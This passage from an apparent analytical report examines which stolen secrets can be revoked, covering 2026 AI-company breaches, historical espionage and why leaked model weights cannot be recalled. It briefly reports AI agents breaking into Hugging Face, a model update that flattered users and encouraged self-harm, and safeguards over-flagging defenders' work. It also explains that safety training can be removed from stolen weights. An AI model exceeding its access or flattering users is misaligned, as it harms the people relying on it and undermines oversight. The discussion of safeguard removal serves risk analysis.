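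Medical histories and private conversations lack even this partial remedy, because their value to a blackmailer lies in what they reveal. Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, had the records of about 33,000 patients stolen, including therapists' notes. In October 2020 an extortionist demanded money from the company, published some of the records, and then asked individual patients for a few hundred euros each. A Finnish court convicted a man in 2024 and sentenced him to more than six years in prison. By then other people had downloaded the records, and his imprisonment could not make them delete their copies or forget what they had read.

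### Recorded encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper with access to a cable can record encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later. Changing the key protects only new messages, because the recorded ones can still be decrypted with the old key.

Whether a stolen key exposes past sessions depends on how each session's secret was shared. In older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the visitor's computer could send the secret encrypted with the website's long-term public key. Anyone who later stole the matching private key could read any such session they had recorded. Newer versions create temporary keys for each session and then discard them, a design known as forward secrecy. A thief who steals the long-term key can impersonate the site until the owner replaces the key, but cannot read old recordings.

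Forward secrecy would not stop a large quantum computer, which could calculate the private halves of the temporary keys from the public halves in the recording. Nobody has built one big enough. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could break 2048-bit RSA, a widely used form of encryption, in less than a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated that it would take 20 million. Existing machines have far fewer than a million.

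Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test for whether an organisation should already be worried. Let *x* be the number of years for which its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption it uses now. The organisation has a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

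The organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year *y*, and that message must stay secret until year *y* + *x*. If the quantum computer arrives sooner, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a company's messages must stay secret for 10 years, switching to quantum-resistant encryption will take 8, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away. Because 10 plus 8 is more than 15, some messages will be exposed while they still need to be secret. Those sent in the first five years will no longer need to be secret by the time anyone can read them, but those sent between year 5 and year 8 will be readable up to three years too soon. Finishing the switch in five years would prevent this.

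If the data must stay secret for 25 years, *x* alone is larger than *z*, so even a company that changed its encryption overnight could not protect messages recorded during the previous ten years.

The inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of *z*, and experts' estimates vary by decades. It also assumes that somebody is recording the data. Intelligence services have an obvious motive to do so, but storage costs money, so they would have to choose their targets. No public evidence shows how much they have kept.

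In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It has proposed to disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that such protection already covered more than half of the human web traffic on its network. Data recorded earlier under the vulnerable methods remains exposed.

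### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Two intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026 exposed nearly all these types of data. Fireworks is an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, settings that often hold passwords and keys, from a limited number of customer accounts. On 9 October the company published a bulletin saying it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or personal information.

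Then, on 23 October, hackers attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they went through that company to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful access to its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

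On 9 November the company revised its statement to list account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these losses to the first intrusion, while Greig links the loss of the datasets to the second. Fireworks attributed the first intrusion to a criminal group that wanted to resell access to AI models.

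The stolen weights belonged to customers. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* refers to the weights and datasets of "certain customers", and 杨's summary of the bulletin describes unfinished weights from a small number of them. Fireworks has not named these customers. Nothing published suggests that the thieves took a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Copies of the open-weight models would have been worth little to the thieves because anyone can download them.

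The word "incomplete" leaves some doubt about the damage. It probably means that training had not finished, in which case the model may already work fairly well. If it means that the thieves copied only part of the files, they may have nothing usable. The owners cannot revoke a complete copy, because it doesn't need permission from their servers to run.

The billing data included addresses, invoices and account balances, but no card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. Customers cannot withdraw this data, and it could help a criminal write a convincing fake invoice, though it will become less useful as balances and contracts change. Datasets are a more lasting loss, because a competitor could train on them and some contain information about other people.

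Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October, the day Fireworks issued its first bulletin, and Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks. The thieves had copied drivers' names, addresses, birth dates and driving licence numbers. Notices in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island covered 7,870 people. Uber later told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

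Uber's alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks did not go off because the intruders used Fireworks's own credentials. Uber offered drivers identity-theft and credit monitoring. States could issue new licence numbers, as Australian states did, but the drivers' names and birth dates would stay the same.

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to sort its customers' conversations with an AI assistant into categories. When Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, Notion believed that the intruders had reached only artificial test data. It disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there, which prevented further theft but did not affect the thieves' copies. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that by 8 November Notion had confirmed that the thieves had real transcripts.

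According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the transcripts came from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces, and most could not be matched to a customer. They did not include authors' names or workspace identifiers, but they did include whatever people had typed, which could be a name, a business plan or a password. Notion advised affected users to replace any credentials they had pasted into the chats, which would make the stolen ones useless, but no similar step was available for the rest of the text.

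Fireworks has also said it found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked, which seems to contradict Notion's notice. The likely explanation is that Fireworks was referring to live requests, which it does not keep by default, while Notion's transcripts were files stored for a separate sorting job.

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on the editor's privacy mode. Some of the records contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into other business tools at Cursor, which held more credentials, including some that customers had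 sent to its support staff.

Cursor noticed the activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. By then, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker had another credential that could publish to Cursor's add-on marketplace. On 29 October the attacker used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code add-on with an altered copy that tried to give the attacker remote access to users' computers.

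The altered copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to the company update quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Up to 5,000 developers may have received it, but programming errors stopped the remote access from working on many Windows and Mac computers. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

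The sessions had exposed credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01 per cent of Cursor's customers, which was enough to give the attacker further access. Revoking the first key was necessary, but it could not close the other routes the attacker had found in the data that key opened. To be safe, Cursor would have had to search the whole storage area for credentials and replace all of them, along with every credential they could reach, before the attacker reached them.

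### OpenCode, October 2026

The breach at OpenCode, another AI coding tool, was easier to contain because the reported loss was mainly credentials. On 16 October an attacker got into OpenCode Console, where users store their keys for AI companies' models. The breach may have exposed keys for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). OpenCode notified the people affected the next day, told them to revoke and replace their keys, and contacted the three companies.

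Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reported that some users had by then incurred unauthorised charges of between a few hundred dollars and more than $1,000. An AI company can block a stolen key on its own servers, even if the user never reads the warning, and it can cancel or refund the charges. A user whose key gave access to nothing else would then be close to where they started.

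The AI companies may have lost model answers that they could not get back. OpenCode described the attack as large-scale distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If that is right, the attacker wanted the answers more than free computing, and blocking the keys prevents further collection but does not recover the answers already taken. OpenCode has not explained how it reached this conclusion. Reselling access, which Fireworks and Wiz described in similar attacks that autumn, would also explain the heavy use.

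On 27 August 2026, an attacker got into Zeabur, a company that hosts software for developers, through a flaw in one customer's service. The attacker went on to read part of Zeabur's main database, including customers' keys for other services, according to Lin's *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*. Each customer then had to replace those keys through the companies that had issued them. Infobae reported that Zeabur had decided to close because of the incident.

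The types of data compare as follows.

| Type of data | Can it be revoked? | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Yes, once the owner knows which to replace | Anything the thief read, copied or spent while they worked, including other credentials |
| Lists of unfixed flaws | Yes, on each machine that gets the fix | Data from systems that attackers entered before the fix |
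| Source code | No, though it ages as the product changes | Knowledge that helps attackers find new flaws |
| Identity and licence numbers | Possible, but rare | Names, birth dates and addresses copied with them |
| Billing records | No, though they go out of date | Details of who buys what, useful for fraud |
| Fingerprints | No, though systems can stop relying on them alone | The ability to identify the person for life |
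| Medical histories and private conversations | No | Privacy |
| Training datasets | No | Exclusive use of the data, and the privacy of anyone described in it |
| Model weights | No | Exclusive use of a working model |
| Recorded encrypted traffic | No, because a new key protects only new messages | The contents, if somebody breaks the old encryption while they still matter |

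## What can an intelligence service do once its secrets are out?

An intelligence service can replace some stolen secrets, such as the settings of a cipher machine, but not others, such as weapon designs, hacking methods and the names of people who spy for it. After a theft, it usually works out what the adversary may have, assumes the adversary has all of it, abandons the affected sources, codes or tools, and builds new ones. This limits later harm, sometimes at great expense, but the adversary keeps whatever it has already learned.

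### Damage assessment

American intelligence agencies must assess the damage whenever a known or suspected leak of classified intelligence may harm national security. *Damage Assessments*, a 2014 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, requires assessors to identify the sources, methods and programmes exposed, how long the leak went on, and how long the affected systems were due to remain in service. They must also estimate the "actual or potential damage", which includes harm that may never happen.

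A full assessment can take years. A Department of Defense (1991) instruction put the formal review last, usually after any prosecution, although units could start limiting the damage at once. Officials therefore have to decide what to abandon before anyone knows exactly what the adversary has. They may overestimate the loss and throw away sources and tools that were still safe, or underestimate it and leave a source in danger or keep using a code that the adversary can read.

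Sometimes the assessors have no list of stolen files. Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), sold the Soviet Union what he remembered of his work. After his conviction in 1986, interrogators spent July to December trying to establish what he had told his Soviet contacts. At one point they tried something close to hypnosis, according to an NSA history that the National Archives has released in part.

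### Atomic bomb designs, 1940s

Several people working on the Manhattan Project passed its atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. Some of the others stayed hidden for decades. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, a fourth spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, until 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

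The designs did not help the Soviet programme much at first. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work. The historian David Holloway described this in *Stalin and the Bomb* (summarised in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency. A KGB officer later said this was because Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, had doubted the intelligence. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the United States used the bomb on Japan.

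Kurchatov then chose to follow the American route. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, acknowledged in the 1990s that the first Soviet bomb had copied the American plutonium design. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and prisoners mined some of it, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's book. It also had to build reactors and make its own plutonium and explosives.

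Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and three years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, telling an interviewer that it was "maybe one or two years at most". The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies that they saved two or three years. Soviet scientists had reason to play down the spies' help, while retired Soviet intelligence officers, who had reason to play it up, claimed much more of the credit in the 1990s.

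The disagreement is partly about what held the project back. If the shortage of uranium set the pace, a finished design could not have saved much time, because there would have been no fuel for the bomb. Soviet scientists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful, which they tested in 1951. The date is consistent with the copied design having saved about two years, but by then they had learned a great deal from building the copy, so the 1951 test doesn't show how quickly they would have succeeded without it.

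American forecasts are also a poor baseline for estimating how much time the spies saved. In 1946, one group of experts estimated that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb. In 1948, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought it would need at least another four and said he would not be surprised if it had no bomb before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Using Compton's 1970 date would imply that the spies saved decades, but much of that gap reflects his low opinion of Soviet industry.

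The United States learned of Fuchs's spying in 1949, when its codebreakers deciphered a wartime message from the Soviet mission in New York, as London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounted. The Americans had kept copies of the enciphered traffic for years. Fuchs confessed and went to prison in Britain, but the Soviet Union had already tested the bomb he helped it copy. The United States could not change how plutonium behaves, so it could regain its lead only by building a better weapon. In January 1950, days after the confession, President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb, mainly in response to the Soviet test.

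How much the lost years of nuclear monopoly mattered depends on what the United States would have done with them. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the West had shown little inclination to exploit its monopoly. But some historians argue that having a bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

### The Walker ring, 1967–1985

John Walker, a US Navy communications officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to sell secrets, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). He sold them for almost 18 years, later with the help of a friend, his brother and his son. The most valuable were key lists, which gave the settings that operators entered into the Navy's cipher machines and changed regularly.

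To read the Navy's enciphered messages, the Soviet Union needed the messages, the machine and the key. It could record the messages because the Navy sent them by radio. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship carrying a working KW-7, one of the Navy's main cipher machines. The NSA's historian found ample indirect evidence, but no direct proof, that the machine reached Moscow. Cipher systems are supposed to remain secure after the loss of a machine as long as the keys stay secret, and the United States modified the KW-7 instead of replacing it. Walker then sold the manual for the modified version, according to Station HYPO, a website on naval codebreaking.

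Walker mostly sold keys that had already expired. He had 72 hours after use to destroy each one, and he copied it first. Every few months he left a batch of copies for a Soviet agent. The Soviets could then read the messages they had recorded while those keys were in force. After the arrests in 1985, new keys and tighter controls could protect only the messages the Navy had not yet sent.

The first estimate of the damage was too optimistic. About a month after the Walker arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, said it had the problem "bounded" and could move on. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) recounts that within weeks a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's keys had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the deciphering claimed that his staff of only 25 deciphered few messages a day. The NSA's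 historian could not determine which account was right.

Captain Esmond Smith, a Navy intelligence officer, thought the individual messages had probably lost most of their tactical value by the time anyone in Moscow read them. He thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned from them about its own weaknesses and the direction of American weapons development. Boris Solomatin, the KGB officer who recruited Walker, made a similar point in comparing Walker with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed the agency's Soviet sources. Solomatin said that naming a source was "a one-time event", while Walker had helped the Soviet Union understand over many years how the American military thought. The Navy could not change how it fought as quickly as its keys, which it could replace overnight.

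The remedies were mostly rules to prevent another such theft. In 1985 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, ordered a 10 per cent cut in the number of people cleared to see secrets, then 4.3 million, according to a press report of the time, *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. In 1988 officials decided to put more emphasis on having two people present whenever anyone handled keys. The NSA also pressed for electronic keys, which leave less paper for a clerk to copy.

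### Thefts the victim does not notice

Saudi Aramco's staff could see that somebody had attacked their computers, but the US Navy learned of the Walker spy ring only because Walker's former wife went to the FBI. Soviet ships had kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises, and investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Richard Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, privately wondered whether somebody was reading the Navy's messages, but he had no proof.

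Smith thought cost and wishful thinking discouraged suspicion. Changing the Navy's cipher systems worldwide would have been so expensive that nobody would order it without hard evidence, and the NSA, which was responsible for the systems, may have been slow to look for faults in its own work. New systems would also have failed while Walker and his friend Jerry Whitworth handled the keys, because they could have sold the new keys too.

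A thief who wants to keep reading an adversary's messages has to hide that access, which limits how the thief can use them. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read many German naval messages, and the Allies used them to steer convoys away from submarines. They told only a handful of senior naval officers about the codebreaking and prepared a cover story for each operation that relied on it. The British feared that sinking too many submarines at remote meeting points would make the Germans change their ciphers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's earlier version of Smith's article. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, suspected a leak several times, but his intelligence service assured him that the ciphers were safe.

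The KGB was equally careful with Walker. It allowed him only a few deliveries a year and refused his offers of more. Solomatin said the KGB gave North Vietnam little of the material, and only in general terms, to protect its source. Another KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, maintained that the North Vietnamese had benefited. If Solomatin was right, protecting Walker also kept North Vietnam from using some of the stolen information.

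The thief may lose the source if the victim finds out. After the First World War, British officials and writers revealed that the Admiralty had read German messages. The German military responded with better Enigma machines and more one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if the users keep the pads secret and never reuse them. According to a historical paper by the NSA (1960), German traffic did not change at first, but years later many important German networks had become unreadable.

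A victim can also shut out a thief without knowing there is one. In early 1942 the German navy changed its submarines' Enigma machines, apparently as a routine improvement, and the British could not read the submarines' messages for ten months. Routine changes work against a thief who has to break each new cipher, but not against one with a source inside, as the KGB had.

If the victim discovers the theft and keeps quiet, it can mislead the thief. In the early 1980s a French source inside the KGB revealed which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to steal. The CIA then arranged for some of it to be faulty, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the plan.

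### The Shadow Brokers, 2016–2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools online and offering others for sale. The most important was EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for more than five years, and a former employee said using the tool was "like fishing with dynamite", according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald.

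After the Shadow Brokers first released NSA tools, Obama administration officials decided that the agency should warn the companies whose products were at risk, because the tools had already lost much of their intelligence value. In January 2017 the group posted screenshots showing that it had the NSA's Windows tools, according to Russo, a researcher at Indiana University. Microsoft cancelled its monthly update in February, and on 14 March it fixed the flaw that one of those tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

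The fix protected computers against the NSA's own copy of the tool as well as the stolen one. The agency could protect other people only by giving up the secret, and it did so after losing exclusive control of it.

Many owners did not install the fix. On 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft released it, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 300,000 computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, and disrupted hospitals in Britain. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Some victims had old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer fixed for free. Microsoft released a fix for those versions only after the attack had begun.

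On 27 June a second attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world and disabled their computers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. FedEx estimated that the attack on its European subsidiary cost $300 million, and a White House assessment put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to spread to others that had the fix, so it would have done some of its damage without the stolen tool.

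Critics disagree about whether the NSA should have told Microsoft years earlier. Richard Ledgett, its former deputy director, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". Fortune (2017) quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, comparing the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a missile can be used only once but anyone can copy a published program. It also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who can patch their software so that the program no longer works against it. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the warning to Microsoft had worked and the failure was that no senior official had told the public how urgent the fix was.

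The NSA was still rebuilding in November 2017, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It had cut back operations while it replaced much of its arsenal, and projects that some staff had worked on for a decade were shut down. Investigators questioned employees, gave some of them polygraph tests and asked others to hand over their passports. Experienced hackers left for better-paid jobs, although the agency denied that morale had suffered. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said that after such a leak "you essentially have to start over".

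None of the leaked files was newer than 2013, so the NSA had some reason to think its latest tools were safe. But after 15 months it still did not know whether a hacker or an employee had taken the files, and it could not be sure the theft had stopped. It has never publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a hacking group that others have linked to China was using versions of the NSA's tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers' first release. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack. Using a hacking tool exposes it to the target, so the group may have obtained some of these tools without anyone stealing the NSA's files.

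### CIA sources in China, from 2010

In late 2010, the Chinese authorities began arresting people who were secretly working for the CIA. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 sources in about two years, including at least a dozen killed. *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (Foreign Policy, 2018) cites officials who put the number of executions higher, in the dozens. All the counts come from unnamed officials, and no government has published one.

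The CIA could not tell how China had found the agency's sources. In a joint inquiry with the FBI, some investigators suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken into the system that sources used to send messages, according to Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017). The first theory called for catching the traitor and the second for replacing the system. Either step alone would have left sources exposed if the other theory was right.

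The suspected traitor was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA before the losses began. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China and received 19 years in prison, but prosecutors did not prove that he had exposed the sources. By 2018, officials mostly blamed the communications system. According to Business Insider's summary, the CIA had brought the system over from the Middle East, where the agency's opponents were less skilled.

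Public evidence now supports the view that the system, which worked through hidden functions on ordinary-looking websites, exposed the sources. *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022), from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that its researchers started from a single site and found 885 of them using public records. A capable intelligence service could presumably have done the same and then watched who visited them. China could have found the sources this way, though a traitor could also have helped. The arrests came years before the known copying of OPM's files, so those files cannot explain them.

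China arrested the sources it discovered, whereas the British and the KGB had hidden what they knew. It could have left the sources in place and fed them false information, but the arrests ended the spying at once and frightened anyone thinking of replacing them. The arrests also alerted the CIA, but by the time its officers understood what was happening, China had already seized many of the people it had identified. An agency that discovers such a leak in time can warn its sources or help them escape. The only remedy for the rest is to stop using whatever exposed them.

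A spy network takes years to build because officers have to find people with access to secrets who will accept the risk, and win their trust. In July 2023, more than a decade after the losses, CIA director William Burns said the agency had "made progress" in rebuilding its network in China. New recruits may restore some of the agency's access, but it cannot bring back the people China killed.

### The Snowden dispute

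Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of classified files and in 2013 gave many of them to journalists, who published some. The published files showed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In January 2014 James Clapper told senators that Snowden's was the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. In 2016 the House intelligence committee said that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents and concluded that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

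Officials reached such conclusions partly by assuming the worst. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that his agency assumed Snowden had taken everything he had touched. Snowden, who went to live in Russia, said he had taken no secret files there, according to an October 2013 summary in ChinaFile. The House committee warned that American troops would face greater risk if Russia or China had the military files, but it did not show publicly that either country had them. The assumption is a sensible basis for protecting troops, because an unnecessary precaution does less harm than a missed one, but it is weaker evidence of the harm Snowden actually caused.

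Kaspersky, a Russian security company, used code names from Snowden's published files to search for NSA software on its customers' computers, according to officials quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The NSA hurried to replace the software in many countries, and after Kaspersky updated its antivirus program in 2015, the agency temporarily lost a considerable flow of intelligence. In June 2014 the NSA's new director, Michael Rogers, said he had seen terrorist groups change how they communicated, but that the sky was not falling. Many officials later judged the Shadow Brokers' release much worse than Snowden's because it included working tools, while his files mostly described what the NSA could do.

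The strongest claims are also the hardest to check. In June 2015 the Sunday Times reported, citing unnamed British officials, that Russia and China had decrypted Snowden's files and that Britain had moved spies out of danger. One of the reporters then told CNN that the newspaper had published what it believed to be the government's position, and he could not say how officials knew the files had been decrypted. Giving proof would show Russia and China which losses hurt and how the agency had found out. Agencies therefore have a real reason to stay silent, but silence would also protect an official who exaggerated.

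Agencies can gain from overstating a loss when they want a leaker punished or their powers preserved, and from understating it when the failure was their own, as the Navy may have done in its first statements about Walker. Outsiders rarely find out which has happened unless someone with access to the secret record checks. In 2020 an American appeals court checked a related claim, that the phone-records programme Snowden exposed had helped to catch men who sent money to Somali militants. The judges, who also found that the programme had broken the law, wrote that officials' public statements suggesting it had helped were inconsistent with the classified evidence. No court has checked the claims about the damage Snowden did against the secret record, and the House committee complained in 2016 that the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of what he took and did not plan to examine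 most of the rest.

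## Why can a leaked AI model not be recalled?

Changing a stolen password or a Navy cipher setting makes the stolen copy useless, but a leaked AI model works without its owner, so the developer has nothing comparable to change. A stranger can keep using the copy on their own computer, and the developer cannot see what they ask it. The harm depends on who has the copy, what hardware they have and whether they could have downloaded a similar model for free.

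### Running a stolen model

The weights are large tables of numbers. To run the model, a computer converts text into numbers, uses the tables to perform a fixed sequence of calculations on them, and converts the result back into text. A thief therefore needs hardware that can hold the tables, the model's design (the sequence of calculations), and people who can implement that design on the hardware.

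The hardware needed to run a stolen model is expensive but not rare. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which just fits in the memory of a single server with eight high-end AI chips. A thief could buy such a server for a few hundred thousand dollars or rent one. Leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, so a stolen one might need several servers. That would be enough for an intelligence unit or a research team, though a company serving millions of customers needs many thousands of chips.

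Banerjee argues in an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that stolen weights reveal how the model is built but not much else. A reader replied that this depends on the format, since a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file that also describes the model's structure. Missing details would slow a thief down, but Banerjee expects that anyone able to reach the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's other secrets, which might include the software that runs the model. The skills needed to use a stolen model are fairly common because engineers can practise on open-weight models.

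*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, describes possession of a frontier model's weights as an "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model, train it further and profit from it without new research. Soviet physicists who had the American bomb design still needed years to find uranium and build reactors, but a thief with a complete set of weights and a suitable server could probably have the model working in days or weeks.

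### What the developer can no longer do

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers or a cloud partner's, so it can refuse customers' requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted attempts to use its Claude models for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, among other things, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and passed some of it to the authorities. Anthropic could do none of this with a stolen copy, because the requests would never reach it.

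The developer also loses the ability to correct or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran itself. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already had.

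If a company discovers a dangerous fault in its model after a theft, it can fix the fault for its customers but not in the thief's copy, and the thief may prefer to leave the fault in place.

Safeguards give little protection once the weights are out. Many developers run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, but these are not part of the weights, so a thief can run the model without them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. Casper and colleagues conclude that this is possible with any model, given enough data and effort, so protective techniques can only make it take more work. Thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled are already available online.

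Removing a model's safeguards also costs far less than building the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more durable protection, because the model never learns it. In experiments that Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One team's filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that a form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering is also a poor fit for skills with both harmful and useful applications. The ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers,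 so a developer that sells it cannot leave it out, and anyone who steals the weights gets it too.

### Open release and secret theft

Most research on models outside their developers' control concerns open-weight models. Casper and colleagues write that these models spread "quickly and irreversibly". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every check before release more important. The chairmen of two House committees compared Chinese open-weight models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Engineers can find and remove a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

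A secretly stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, but fewer people have it. Anyone can hold a copy of published weights, and everyone knows they are available. Stolen weights are at first held by one thief or a few, who usually have reasons to stay quiet. A government that published a stolen American model would face diplomatic consequences, as Banerjee points out, and would also give the model to its rivals. While the thief keeps the model secret, ordinary criminals do not get it. In principle the police could seize every copy, as they may have done with Capital One's customer records, but they are unlikely to reach copies held by a foreign intelligence service.

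Secrecy also deprives other people of the benefits of publication, so if a secret model is stolen, only the thief gains. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged their work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that open models help defenders find and fix flaws.

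A developer that publishes a model knows when it will lose control of it and can prepare. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access gradually, documenting the model, and then relying on the websites that distribute it and the companies that build on it to watch for misuse. If a model is stolen secretly, there may be no such websites or companies to watch for misuse, and the developer may not know about the theft.

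### LLaMA and Mistral

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, somebody made a secret copy public by posting it online. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, which made the files harder to find but did not affect people who had already downloaded them. By mid-March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

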